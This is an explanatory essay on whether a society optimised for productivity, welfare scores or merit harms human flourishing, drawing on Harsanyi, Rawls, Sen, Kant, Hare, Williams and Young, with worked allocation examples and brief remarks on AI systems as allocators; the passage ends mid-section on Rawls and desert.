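# Would a society optimised for measured productivity erode human flourishing? Utility metrics, merit systems and welfare-maximising government

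## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Governments, employers and public services use numbers to make many of their decisions. Finance ministries follow gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what a country produces), warehouses count items picked per hour, universities rank applicants by grades, and AI systems now generate some of the scores. Religious and secular critics fear that running a society this way erodes things people value for their own sake, such as dignity and compassion, and that the numbers could still look good while this happens.

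Pope Leo XIV (2026) gave the religious version of the claim in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a papal letter on Church teaching) about AI: "The value of persons, however, does not depend on what they achieve or produce" (quoted in Business Today's *Pope Leo XIV warns AI could deepen inequality, erase human dignity*). A La Nación column on the encyclical, *¿Cuánto vale una persona?* ("How much is a person worth?"), restates the point without the theology, using an idea that goes back to Immanuel Kant, that a person is an end and never simply an instrument for other ends. The column also concedes, as any serious version of the claim must, that every society has to produce wealth and organise work, so there is nothing wrong in itself with assessing a worker by productivity or a student by results. The problem starts when such measures become the main way of judging a person's worth.

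In its strongest form, the claim is that a society may have good reasons to measure output, welfare or merit, but that harm follows when one measure determines who gets help, work and standing, and decision makers push that measure as high as it will go. Whatever the measure leaves out will then lose every time it competes with what the measure includes, and people will gradually come to regard one another as their scores. This combines a moral claim with a prediction, and someone could accept the first but not the second. They might agree that a person's worth has nothing to do with output, yet doubt that counting output changes how people treat each other, since many offices set sales targets and also send flowers when a colleague's father dies.

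### The vocabulary

Productivity is output per unit of input, which the OECD (2021) describes as the efficiency with which an economy turns inputs into output. A bakery that makes 200 loaves in an eight-hour shift produces 25 loaves an hour; with a better oven, it might produce 30. This ratio doesn't measure whether the bakers are exhausted. Still, the OECD (2019) calls labour productivity an essential driver of changes in living standards, and the New Zealand Productivity Commission's *What is productivity?* explains that when a country produces more with what it has, there is more to go around.

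Welfare, or well-being, is how well a person's life goes for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines it as what is non-instrumentally good for someone, meaning good for them in itself rather than for what it leads to. Welfare is broader than health and different from moral goodness, since giving money to charity may be admirable without being good for the giver. Someone who weighs a highly paid job against living near friends and family is asking about welfare. Philosophers disagree about whether it consists in pleasure, the satisfaction of desires, or a list of goods such as friendship and achievement.

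Flourishing is a broader idea of a good life that includes relationships, meaning, character and health as well as satisfaction. Some writers, as Badhwar notes in *Objectivity and Subjectivity in Theories of Well-being*, use the word simply as another name for well-being. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) uses the Harvard researcher Tyler VanderWeele's definition, that people flourish to the extent that every part of their life goes well, including their surroundings. VanderWeele's survey measure covers happiness, health, meaning, character, social relationships and financial security. He includes financial security as a means to the others.

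A utility metric is a number that represents benefit or welfare and is used to compare options or people. For example, a town council might ask residents to rate their lives from 0 to 10, then fund a park instead of a bus lane because the park would add more points. The rating is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what matters.

Merit means the qualities or performance that a system rewards. An orchestra that hires the best player at a blind audition rewards merit. Desert means what others owe a person because of what that person did or is. A neighbour who returns a lost wallet deserves thanks, even if no system rewards honesty.

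Dignity is the standing every person has regardless of performance or usefulness. A care worker respects it by knocking before entering the room of a resident with advanced dementia. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) draws on the philosopher Stephen Darwall and defines dignity as an especially weighty form of respect owed to someone as a person. The paper calls dignity a "debate stopper" because people appeal to it to rule out any justification that treats someone as a mere means. It also describes personhood as a status that a community collectively enacts, which affects whether dignity can "erode". On the Kantian view, a scoring system could lead people to disregard someone's dignity but could not remove it. If the status depends on what a community does, bad practice could damage dignity itself.

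Compassion is concern for another's suffering that moves one to relieve it, as when a clerk sees a widower struggling with a form and comes round the counter to help.

### Five objections in one

The general complaint about a society run on numbers contains at least five objections, and a person can hold some without the rest.

- Output is the wrong target, because goods per hour are only a means to a good life.
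- Any measure is incomplete, so even a measure of welfare will leave out part of what matters.
- Maximising a total ignores individuals, since it permits large losses for one person whenever others gain more.
- Rewarding merit ties a person's standing to performance.
- Being scored, above all by a machine, weakens care and respect between people.

A small example helps to distinguish them. A helper has 12 hours to divide among Ana, Ben and Cal. Ana runs a shop, Ben repairs bicycles, and Cal is housebound and produces nothing for sale. An hour of help adds 30 units of output if it goes to Ana, 20 if to Ben and none if to Cal. The same hour adds 1 unit of well-being for Ana, 2 for Ben and 4 for Cal.

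| Rule for dividing the hours | Ana | Ben | Cal | Total output | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise output | 12 | 0 | 0 | 360 | 12 |
| Maximise well-being | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 48 |
| Equal shares | 4 | 4 | 4 | 200 | 28 |
| In proportion to output per hour | 7.2 | 4.8 | 0 | 312 | 16.8 |

Maximising output yields a quarter of the well-being that the same 12 hours could produce. Utilitarians have the most reason to object, because they hold that the right act or policy is the one that produces the greatest total welfare, and that output has no value of its own. Ruan and colleagues largely share this objection to output as a target. They describe productivity, engagement and financial return as incomplete stand-ins for human welfare, and warn that AI amplifies whatever objective its designers build into it.

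Defenders of output can fairly reply that output pays for help. Suppose every 10 units of output pay for one more hour of it. Ana's 360 units then buy 36 hours, and if those hours go to Cal, they add 144 units of well-being, three times what he would have got from the original 12 hours. This holds only if somebody spends the money on Cal.

Now suppose the well-being figures come from a mood questionnaire that misses a friendship growing between Ben and the helper, worth another 3 units an hour to Ben. An hour with Ben is really worth 5 units, so the best use of the time would be to give him all of it, for 60 units. A helper who trusts the questionnaire gives it all to Cal and gets 48. According to *Culture in the Code* (2026), AI systems have a double gap of this kind because they optimise objectives that stand in for goals, and the goals themselves represent values imperfectly. Goodhart's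 law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim at it, would widen the gap further.

A utilitarian can accept all this and ask for a better questionnaire. Ruan and colleagues attempt one as part of their work, with separate scores for physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. They also point to a benchmark for AI models that combines its scores using a geometric mean, which gives a lower result than an ordinary average when the scores are uneven. For example, scores of 9 and 1 have an ordinary average of 5 but a geometric mean of 3, the square root of 9 times 1.

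A stronger version of the incompleteness objection holds that the missing pieces don't belong on one scale. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) argues that a rise in GDP and the loss of meaning when a traditional livelihood disappears do not share a scale. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon doubted that any theory would explain how success in one's aims, for example, compares with personal relations as part of a good life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that people do weigh such things, for instance when they consider a well-paid job far from home. That seems right, but choosing between two goods in one's own life takes much less precision than adding up units across a population. Utilitarians need at least a rough scale to do that.

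The disagreement over totals goes deeper, because a better questionnaire would not resolve it. Even if the figures are exactly right, the welfare-maximising rule gives Ana and Ben no help. Aggregation, which means adding gains and losses across people into one total, counts Cal's gain as fully making up for their loss, although his gain does nothing for them. Critics say this overlooks the separateness of persons. Utilitarians reject the objection. They ask what could justify moving an hour from Cal to Ana, which would take 4 units from one person to give 1 to another. They would add that real gains usually shrink as help accumulates. If Cal's gain per hour fell from 4 to 1 after his sixth hour, the maximising rule would give the other six hours to Ben, for a total of 36, but Ana would still get nothing.

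Changing the weights doesn't remove the problem either. Ruan and colleagues add up people's flourishing in a weighted sum and divide the change by its cost, a ratio they call Return on Flourishing. With equal weights, and an hour of help costing the same for everyone, maximising that ratio also means giving all 12 hours to Cal. If Ana has five times the weight of the others, all 12 go to Ana. As long as each hour brings a given person the same gain, maximising a weighted sum gives one person all the hours, except in a tie. Ruan and colleagues seem aware of the danger, since they call for safeguards against unacceptable losses to particular groups. But such safeguards limit the maximising of the sum, which is part of what the critics want.

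Sharing hours in proportion to output produces less output than giving them all to Ana and less well-being than sharing them equally. Many people would still find it fair that Ana gets more than Ben because her hours yield more, but defenders of the rule need a justification other than total output or well-being. They might say that Ana deserves the help, or that people work harder when help follows results, which the table can't capture because it holds effort fixed. The objection about standing concerns Cal's zero. The figure accurately describes what he sells, but the worry is that his neighbours, and eventually Cal himself, will take it as a measure of his worth as a person. This worry goes back at least to Michael Young's 1958 satire on meritocracy. Defenders of merit systems answer that selection on merit replaced selection by family and connections, and that ranking violinists at an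 audition doesn't rank their worth as people.

The objection to scoring could apply even if every hour went to the right person. Cal might get his 12 hours because a neighbour noticed that he had stopped answering the door, or because a form put him at the top of a list. Critics suspect that if help is allocated by form often enough, neighbours stop looking out for each other. Economists and psychologists call this crowding out, where introducing one motive, such as a payment or a score, weakens another. A utilitarian can accept this objection in principle, and would count it as a harm if scoring made people less caring, then ask how large that harm is.

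### When the allocator is an AI system

An allocator is the person, rule or AI system that decides who receives a scarce good. Replacing the helper with an AI system changes some of the conditions around the arithmetic, but not the arithmetic itself.

The most obvious difference between human helpers and a model is scale. A thousand helpers who misjudge people will err in different directions, and some of their errors will cancel, whereas one model working from one faulty questionnaire makes the same error in every household. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* similarly argues that running a society under a single evaluation function makes it worse at noticing its own mistakes, much as a machine-learning model that fits its training data too closely fails on new cases. This conclusion depends on the paper's own theory of how minds and societies learn, so it is better read as a hypothesis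 than as a finding.

Consistency is partly a benefit. People in the same position could get the same answer at any office, and nobody would lose out because an official was tired or had a favourite. Faster decisions might get Cal help today instead of in three weeks, but they would also apply a bad rule to everyone before the first complaint arrived.

A person can also make an exception. A human helper who comes to do Ana's accounts and learns that her mother died that morning can put the accounts away. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* argues that treating someone with dignity requires attention to a good deal of context, and a short list of scored criteria leaves that context out. Pope Leo XIV warns against handing decisions on employment, credit and public services wholly to automated systems, according to Religion News Service's *Pope Leo applies Catholic social teaching to artificial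 intelligence*. Quoting Pope Francis, he says that such systems have no knowledge of compassion, mercy or forgiveness, or of "the hope that people are able to change".

Researchers can test whether a machine can spot a case that calls for an exception, which is a separate question from whether it can know compassion. A language model can read Ana's letter and recommend leniency, but someone must have the authority to act on the recommendation. An organisation that bought the system to save on staff may have kept nobody with that authority. *Positive Alignment* (2026) adds that a system could obey every explicit rule and still degrade people's autonomy or their trust in one another at scale. This warning needs evidence from systems in use.

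The five objections call for different evidence. Surveys of whether people in more productive countries flourish more, and workplace records of how output targets affect workers, both bear on whether output is the wrong target. On incomplete measures, formal models establish which assumptions make maximising harmful, and records of real quotas and scores indicate how often those assumptions hold. Whether Cal should get all 12 hours requires philosophical argument and couldn't be settled by experiment, though hospitals that ration by expected benefit show how the policy works out for the patients who lose by it. The objection to merit rests partly on argument about desert and partly on how ranking affects the people at the bottom. Whether scoring weakens care is the most empirical of the five questions. Experiments on people can isolate the effect of a fine or a score, but usually at small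 stakes and over short periods. Records from benefit offices cover higher stakes, with much less control over other causes. Tests of AI systems show how a model divides goods in invented cases, but not how people respond to being on its list.

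## Philosophical argument: the case against maximising total welfare

People who want a government to maximise total welfare usually start from equality. Everyone's welfare counts the same, so a duke's toothache matters no more than a porter's, and a policy that cures more toothaches is better. Most people would accept that. But getting from equal weight to maximising the total takes a further argument, because a government could also treat people as equals by helping whoever is worst off, or by keeping the gaps between them small. The classical utilitarians hardly gave one. Hilary Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum an act's good and bad tendencies over everyone it affects but never justified the sum, and that John Stuart Mill added little.

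The economist John Harsanyi filled the gap in 1955 with a proof whose premises never mention adding welfare up.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem is about prospects, which are options with uncertain results, such as an operation with a 90 per cent chance of success. It relies on expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. Suppose a ranking of prospects is complete (any two prospects can be compared) and meets a few consistency conditions. Each outcome can then be assigned a number, its utility, so that the better of two prospects is always the one with the higher probability-weighted average utility. Harsanyi made three assumptions.

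- The ranking of prospects by how good they are for each person obeys expected utility theory.
- The ranking of prospects by how good they are overall obeys it too.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for somebody, it is better overall. Economists call this the ex-ante Pareto principle.

It follows that overall value is a weighted sum of individual utilities, V = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ, where each u is one person's utility and each w is a positive weight.

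*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) works through the proof using fruit as an example. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least. Suppose the overall value is 1 if each gets a banana and 0 if each gets a coconut. If an apple is exactly as good for Ann as an 80 per cent chance of a banana and a 20 per cent chance of a coconut, her utility for an apple is 0.8. Suppose also that Bob's utility for a strawberry, on the same kind of scale, is 0.5.

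Suppose a coin toss decides which fruit Ann and Bob get. In a shared toss, Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry on heads, and both get coconuts on tails. In a split toss, Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut on heads, and Ann gets a coconut and Bob a strawberry on tails. Ann has an even chance of an apple either way, and Bob an even chance of a strawberry, so by the Pareto principle the two tosses are equally good. Half the value of the joint gift therefore equals half the value of Ann's apple alone plus half the value of Bob's strawberry alone, so the joint gift is worth the sum of the two separate gifts. If a banana for either person alone is worth 0.5 overall, the apple adds 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and the strawberry 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, for a total of 0.65.

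An egalitarian who thinks inequality is bad in itself will prefer the shared toss, because Ann and Bob then do well or badly together, whereas the split toss always leaves one of them worse off than the other. Greaves accepts that this is a principled reason to reject the Pareto principle for prospects. Harsanyi's defenders can answer that choosing the shared toss benefits nobody, since it gives neither Ann nor Bob a better chance.

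The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on one set of probabilities, and it fails when people use their own, according to *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023). A whole village might favour a dam because half expects it to stop the floods and half expects it to burst and bring compensation, but that agreement would be a poor reason to build it. Small departures from unanimity do less damage. According to *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025), a decision maker who violates the Pareto principle only slightly still ends up close to a weighted sum.

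The three premises don't require equal weights. A ranking that counted Ann's utility ten times as heavily as Bob's would satisfy all of them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal weights by adding a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) offers a new proof of the weighted sum, with an extra condition that implies equal weights.

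Amartya Sen, and later John Weymark, accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that the result was utilitarianism. Harsanyi's utilities represent how good gambles are for people, and the proof does not link them to amounts of welfare. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare an outcome in which two people each have 5 units of well-being with another in which one person has 10 and the other has none. Total well-being is 10 in both, but total utility is about 4.5 in the equal outcome and 3.2 in the unequal one. A government that maximised total utility would choose the equal outcome, so it could satisfy Harsanyi's premises without aiming to maximise total well-being.

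Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think Sen is right about this, but they point out that the theorem still links how much risk is good for one person to how much inequality is acceptable between people. If playing double-or-quits with one's well-being is exactly as good as keeping it, utilitarianism follows. If caution is better, the worse off should get extra weight. The link is easy to see in Harsanyi's related thought experiment, in which someone has an equal chance of being anybody. If that person allocates the helper's 12 hours from the earlier example and only the average matters, Cal should get everything, for an expected 16 units against 9.3 from equal shares. Under the square-root rule, equal shares are better, at 2.9 against 2.3.

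Greaves defends Harsanyi. She argues that before decision theory, nobody had fixed which quantity "well-being" referred to, much as "twice the size" might describe a box's height or its volume. Harsanyi was therefore free to fix it, and the complaint that he measured the wrong thing has little content. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) respond more formally, adding assumptions that give the theorem's conclusion a utilitarian meaning. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) conceded that a reply by John Broome and Mathias Risse had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored.

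Greaves may well be right about the word, but a choice of units can't settle how much it matters when somebody ends up with very little. It changes the question to how cautious to be on behalf of a single person, which people also disagree about. The theorem is most useful for showing what critics must accept. Anyone who accepts Harsanyi's premises and the principle of impartiality, but still wants to give extra weight to the worse off, must hold that a safe option is better for a single person than a gamble with the same average well-being.

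### Separate lives

A visit to the dentist hurts now but prevents worse pain later, and the person who is hurt is also the one who benefits. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that utilitarians extend this kind of reasoning to a whole society, and that their theory "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Three years later, Robert Nozick developed this objection, arguing that the person made worse off has only one life and that someone else's gain does not make up for the loss.

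The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare replied that equal concern leads directly to utilitarianism, because being concerned for people means seeking their good, and doing so equally means giving their interests equal weight. Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, add that the person who benefits also has only one life. They quote Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who observe that anyone who supports taxing high incomes to help people in need already accepts imposing a cost on one person for another's sake. David Brink makes a similar point about Rawls, whose theory often requires the wealthy to make sacrifices without compensation. These replies defeat the objection if it means that nobody may lose so that another can gain, because hardly any public policy would pass that test.

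Utilitarians may still seem to care about welfare and not about the people who have it. Singer compared people, on this view, to receptacles, where it doesn't matter if one breaks as long as its contents go into another without spilling. In *Value Receptacles*, Chappell imagines Connie, who has enough antivenom for only one of two poisoned people. Because the total welfare will be the same whichever she saves, she feels as indifferent as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell agrees that something has gone badly wrong with Connie, and he blames the idea that only the total has value. On the version of utilitarianism he prefers, each person's welfare is a separate good, so Connie should feel torn and, for the sake of the person she can't save, regret that person's death. In the same way, an art lover might smother a fire with one painting to save five others and still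 mourn the painting.

This answers the charge that anyone who weighs people against each other must regard them as interchangeable. But it doesn't change what Connie would do, since she would follow the same total whether she felt torn or indifferent. Chappell acknowledges that critics can still argue that utilitarianism prescribes the wrong acts. His answer also suits a rescuer choosing between two people in front of them better than it suits a ministry. Nobody can have a separate desire for the good of a person they have never heard of, so for strangers Chappell uses a general concern for aggregate welfare as a placeholder. An official who divides a budget among a million claimants has little besides that general concern to guide the decision.

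Maximising total welfare also lets enough small pleasures outweigh any finite pain. In T. M. Scanlon's example, Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station, and sparing him an hour of severe pain would mean interrupting the broadcast of a football match. Many people think Jones should come first however many viewers are enjoying the game, but a utilitarian can't agree. Chappell and Meissner suggest that the intuition about Jones is untrustworthy, because people respond to a million and a billion in much the same way.

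They also borrow an argument from Derek Parfit against treating small benefits as zero. Parfit considers the principle that giving one person an extra year of life is better than giving any number of other people an extra minute. In a community of just over a million people, applying this principle once for each member gives everyone an extra year. Choosing the minutes every time would have given everyone about a million minutes, or nearly two years, so the principle leaves every member worse off.

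A critic can reply that the minutes only matter because they add up in the same lives, and that in a one-off choice nobody would gain more than a minute. Chappell and Meissner answer that a minute is worth the same whether or not others came before it. There may well be no further argument that settles this. But Parfit's argument suggests that habitually ignoring small benefits is dangerous for a government, which faces the same sort of choice thousands of times.

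Even if the objection succeeds, it doesn't show what to do instead. Rawls thought the separateness of persons supports equality, while Nozick thought it supports individual rights. McKerlie (1988), in *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, therefore distinguishes the claim that separateness counts against one moral view from the claim that it supports another.

### People who gain little and people who gain a lot

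Utilitarianism often has egalitarian results. As *freer than others* in the London Review of Books explains, the same sum of money does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so moving money from rich to poor tends to raise total welfare. This works reliably only if people are alike, and they differ in how well they can turn resources into worthwhile activity. Sen's Stanford lecture *Equality of What?* (1979) used such differences to argue against utilitarianism. A disabled person may get less welfare from extra income than other people do, in which case a maximiser will give that person less income, adding to the disadvantage of the disability.

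Suppose Cal's illness worsens, so that an hour of help brings him 0.5 units of well-being instead of 4. The maximiser who gave him all 12 hours now gives them all to Ben, who gains 2 units an hour, for a total of 24, so Cal loses all his help because he has become harder to help.

Utilitarians would first look for a remedy. If two hours spent fitting a ramp and a handrail would raise Cal's gain to 3 an hour, the remaining ten hours would bring him 30 units, more than Ben could get from all 12. This reasoning justifies a great deal of spending on rehabilitation and accessible buildings. But if nothing can raise Cal's gain, maximising the total gives him none of the hours. Hare's point about equal concern doesn't help, because the maximiser reached that result by counting Cal's interests equally. Sen's objection therefore stands, and it doesn't depend on far-fetched cases.

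Nozick's best-known example is the opposite case, a "utility monster" who gains far more from every resource than other people lose by giving it up. If a newcomer gained 100 units of welfare from each hour of help and never tired of it, maximising total welfare would give her all 12 hours every day, and eventually everything else that Ana, Ben and Cal own. Defenders reply that no human is like this, since the tenth meal of the day does less good than the first, and that we shouldn't put much trust in intuitions about a creature we can't picture. That reply seems fair for advice about human societies, but the example still counts against the principle. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom also argued in 2021 that digital minds might one day gain welfare from resources far more efficiently than people do.

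Many who accept Sen's objection would still add up welfare but give extra weight to gains for the worse off, a view called prioritarianism. Parfit used it to explain Jones's case. Jones comes first because he is so much worse off than the viewers, but enough small benefits to badly off people can still outweigh one large benefit to someone comfortable. How much this helps Cal depends on how much extra weight his gains get. In the table, all three people start from zero, and an hour brings Ana 1 unit, Ben 2 and Cal 0.5.

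| Extra weight for the worse off | Ana's hours | Ben's hours | Cal's hours | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (maximise the total) | 0 | 12 | 0 | 24 |
| Moderate (add square roots of well-being) | 3.4 | 6.9 | 1.7 | 18 |
| Strong (add logarithms of well-being) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| Absolute (raise the lowest level first) | 3.4 | 1.7 | 6.9 | 10.3 |

With moderate priority, Cal still gets the fewest hours. He gets the most only when the priority is very strong, and absolute priority for the worst off has absurd results of its own. Chappell and Meissner point out that someone who took it literally would give the most miserable person on Earth a lollipop before averting a pandemic that would leave that person unharmed.

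Prioritarians also hoped to respect the separateness of persons better than utilitarians do. Michael Otsuka argues in *Prioritarianism and the separateness of persons* (2012) that they fail much as utilitarians do. He objects, among other things, that prioritarianism ignores prudential justifications, which concern a single person's own good. Suppose Ben alone is affected, and he can have 4 units for certain or toss a coin for 10 or nothing. The toss averages 5, so taking it may well be in his interest. But the square-root rule scores the certain option at 2 and the toss at about 1.6, so a moderate prioritarian would refuse the toss on his behalf.

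Otsuka also objects that prioritarians overlook the competing claims of different people. The square-root rule favours 4 units each for Ben and Cal over 10 for one and nothing for the other, by the same arithmetic it applies to Ben's coin toss. But here one person gets nothing so that another can have more, which was not true of the coin toss. Given Harsanyi's theorem, prioritarians must either say that caution really is better for Ben or give up the principle that what is better for everyone in prospect is better overall. Both options have drawbacks, but giving extra weight to the worse off still protects whoever would get nothing better than maximising a plain total does.

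### Dignity and goods without a common scale

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant distinguished things that have a price, which can be replaced by an equivalent, from things that have dignity, which cannot. He thought that persons have dignity. If he was right, an allocator who counts one person's ruin as a fair exchange for two people's comfort mistakenly treats a person as something with a price.

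Utilitarians answer that governments can't avoid trading money against lives. A transport ministry stops spending on crash barriers at some point, and that point implies a rate between the two, whether or not anyone writes it down. Chappell's painting example also supports them, since it separates weighing a thing from thinking it replaceable. A Kantian can concede much of this, because dignity doesn't forbid a ministry to build fewer barriers or a rescuer to choose between two drowning swimmers. Dignity limits what anyone may do to people as a means to a better total, and so rules out testing a drug on prisoners without telling them. The argument about crash barriers doesn't refute that limit, and nobody can hold the limit as a basic principle while also holding that the right act is always the one that maximises total welfare.

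Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that some options cannot be compared on a common scale. Someone who could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist may find neither career better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in law would make law the better choice, but often it doesn't. Chappell is willing to accept such cases. A utilitarian can treat two lives as roughly equal in value, so that adding a dollar to one side does not break the tie. This concession is significant because Harsanyi's proof requires complete rankings. With many rough ties, officials could use total welfare to rule out clearly worse options, but would have to choose among the rest by some other means, such as a vote or a lottery.

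Raz added that refusing to trade is part of some relationships, since a person who would name a price for a friend doesn't understand friendship. Elizabeth Anderson generalised this in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993). People use tools, respect colleagues, admire paintings and love their children, and she argued that ranking all these by the amount of one quantity misdescribes what caring about them involves. Utilitarians reply that a minister who compares a hospice with a bus route needn't love either, and still has only one budget. That reasonably defends comparing programmes, but Anderson worries about what happens when everyone adopts the minister's scale, and only evidence about people can settle whether they would do so.

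Sen and Williams, in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, noted that some critics would broaden utilitarianism's narrow view of what matters, while others would reject consequences as the test of what to do. Tasioulas (2022) applies the wider criticism to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*. He describes an optimising mindset, common among computer scientists and economists, that reduces ethics to satisfying as many human preferences as possible. His alternative recognises a plurality of values, values procedures apart from their results, and makes people's own participation central. Cal might receive the same hours from a ranking as from a panel that hears him out, but on this view the hearing could matter even if it made him no happier. A utilitarian can count the experience of a fair hearing, but only as part of Cal's welfare.

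In *Culture in the Code*, Sonja Schmer-Galunder draws on Aristotle to argue against maximising. Many values have a proper measure but no maximum. Courage, for example, is the right response to a real danger, and someone who always takes the biggest risk has gone beyond courage. A system that pushes such a value as high as possible will therefore overshoot the proper measure. She grants that optimisation is powerful in logistics and route planning, where it is usually clear what counts as better, but objects to its spread into friendship, care and identity.

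This is a weaker objection to maximising welfare than it seems. A cook who wants the best soup doesn't add as much salt as possible, and a utilitarian who wants the most welfare will want people to have the amount of courage that produces it. The argument works much better against a system that maximises one ingredient of welfare, such as the time people spend talking to friends. Schmer-Galunder's further point is harder to answer. Somebody has to decide what flourishing consists of before anyone can maximise it, and a society whose institutions all pursue one answer may stop asking what flourishing is.

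### Rules for citizens and sums for officials

Utilitarians have a general answer to complaints about rights, friendship and compassion. Hare developed it in *Moral Thinking* (1981), where he separated two levels of thought. In daily life, people should follow firm rules and feelings, such as keeping promises and comforting the bereaved, without stopping to calculate. When rules conflict, or when a society is choosing which to teach, people should think critically and ask which rules produce the most welfare. A utilitarian can therefore agree that a nurse who sits with a dying patient without calculating is a better nurse than one who does so because a calculation favours it. On this view, utilitarianism protects rights and compassion because everyone does better when people don't treat them as negotiable.

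How safe rights are under such rules depends on why people need the rules. Hare contrasted ordinary people with an archangel, who knows everything, thinks instantly and has no bias in its own favour, so it could work out the best act every time. Ordinary people need rules because they lack time and information and easily deceive themselves. Officials with fast software and detailed records on every household may come to think these reasons no longer apply to them. They would still have a utilitarian reason to keep the rules, since a right gives people little security if officials can override it whenever they calculate that doing so would increase welfare. But the protection would then depend on a prediction about trust, and a Kantian would object to making rights depend on such a prediction.

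Bernard Williams objected that the two levels can become two classes of people. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had accepted that it might be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly. Williams called the result Government House utilitarianism, after the residences of colonial governors. Under it, a small group knows that welfare is the real standard and manages everyone else, who believe in rights and promises. Even if the governors calculate welfare correctly, the governed can't challenge the reasons for decisions about their own lives, because they don't know what those reasons are.

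Robert Goodin took up the label and defended it in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995), arguing that what makes the theory unattractive as a personal morality makes it suitable for public officials. A father who gives his own child no more weight than a stranger's seems cold, but a housing officer who favours her own child is corrupt. Officials also decide for large numbers of people whom they know mostly through averages, so they have to work by general rules, which people can read and plan around.

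Goodin's reply succeeds against the charge of coldness but is less effective against the charge of secrecy, which still applies wherever officials use a standard they would not publish. A utilitarian can insist on publicity, as Bentham often did, on the ground that rulers who act in secret tend to rule badly. But that makes the case for openness depend on its results, and Williams's critics and allies would disagree about whether it should.

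Much of this dispute is about facts that neither side has established by argument. Hare assumed that people who learn the utilitarian reason for a rule will keep following it wholeheartedly, and Williams doubted that they could. Sen proved that a maximiser would sometimes leave Cal with nothing, but whether a real welfare office with that aim would do so also depends on its budget, whether Cal can appeal, and what the clerk does when Cal phones.

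## Philosophical argument: the case against distributing by merit

A government that maximises total welfare takes no account of what people have done to earn its help. Suppose Ben has worked every evening to build up his repair business, while his rival Cal has let an identical one run down. The government would consider only which of them would gain more from the next hour of help. Many people find that unfair and are drawn to merit systems, which give more to those who have worked well. Critics reply that distributing by merit also does harm, especially to people in Cal's position.

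### Young's satire

The British sociologist Michael Young described a society run entirely on merit in *The Rise of the Meritocracy* (1958), a satire presented as a history written in 2034. Its narrator defines merit as intelligence plus effort (I + E = M). Brouwer (2025) notes in *Meritocracy* that effort is essential to this definition, since the narrator doesn't count a lazy genius as a genius. Tests pick out the clever children of every social class, and the best schools, posts and salaries go to them. The narrator approves of all this and is trying to explain why a populist revolt is gathering, but a publisher's footnote on the last page reports that he was killed in it.

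Young was writing about the Britain of his day, where an exam at about the age of eleven decided which children went to academic grammar schools. He also had in mind colleagues on the left who thought fair selection would be equality enough. In his story the losers suffer because the selection is fair. A porter under the old class system could tell himself that he was as able as a duke and had only been born into a lower class, but he can't believe that after a lifetime of accurate tests.

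This complaint differs from the more familiar one that meritocracy is a sham. The blog post *The Myth of Meritocracy* (2026) makes both complaints. It describes Young's ruling class as convinced it deserves its position and contemptuous of everyone below, then reports that studies of elite universities and employers find credentials matter less than those institutions claim. But someone who thinks the problem is cheating will want stricter tests, which would bring society closer to the one Young feared.

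Several other British academics used the word "meritocracy" in print in 1956, also disapprovingly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meritocracy* (2023). Politicians later took it up as a term of praise. In a 2001 newspaper article, shortly before his death, Young asked them to stop using it.

### Jobs, income and esteem

Deciding who should get a job doesn't settle how much pay or respect the job should bring. China's imperial examinations, which began under the Sui dynasty (581–618), selected officials by ability because able officials were expected to look after people better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the tradition behind the examinations is mostly about government and doesn't hold that income or other jobs should be distributed by merit.

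Aristotle went further, arguing that justice in general means giving people goods in proportion to their merit. If two people have equal merit and a third has twice as much as either, 100 units of a good should be divided 25, 25 and 50. What counts as merit depends on the good. The best flutes, for example, should go to the best players, not to those from the best families.

The flute example makes a good case for filling jobs by merit, because a flute is for playing and a surgeon's post is for operating on people. It is less helpful for setting incomes, because money has no particular function that makes one ability the relevant one. Even if Ana is the best shopkeeper in town, that doesn't determine whether she should earn twice or ten times as much as Ben.

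In practice, the same people tend to get the best jobs and the most money. Loury (2026) describes a substantial correlation between cognitive ability and lifetime earnings, though he adds that institutions shape how ability develops and what it earns. A society could weaken this connection without hiring less able people, for example by choosing surgeons for their skill and taxing high salaries heavily. Esteem is harder to adjust, because governments can't decide what people think of their neighbours.

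### Undeserved talent and Mulligan's defence

John Rawls argued that nobody deserves their natural talents, any more than they deserve to be born into a rich family. Ana is good with numbers, and her parents taught her bookkeeping, but she did nothing to bring about either. Rawls thought that even people's willingness to make an effort depends partly on a fortunate upbringing. If so, a society that distributes income by merit is largely rewarding luck.

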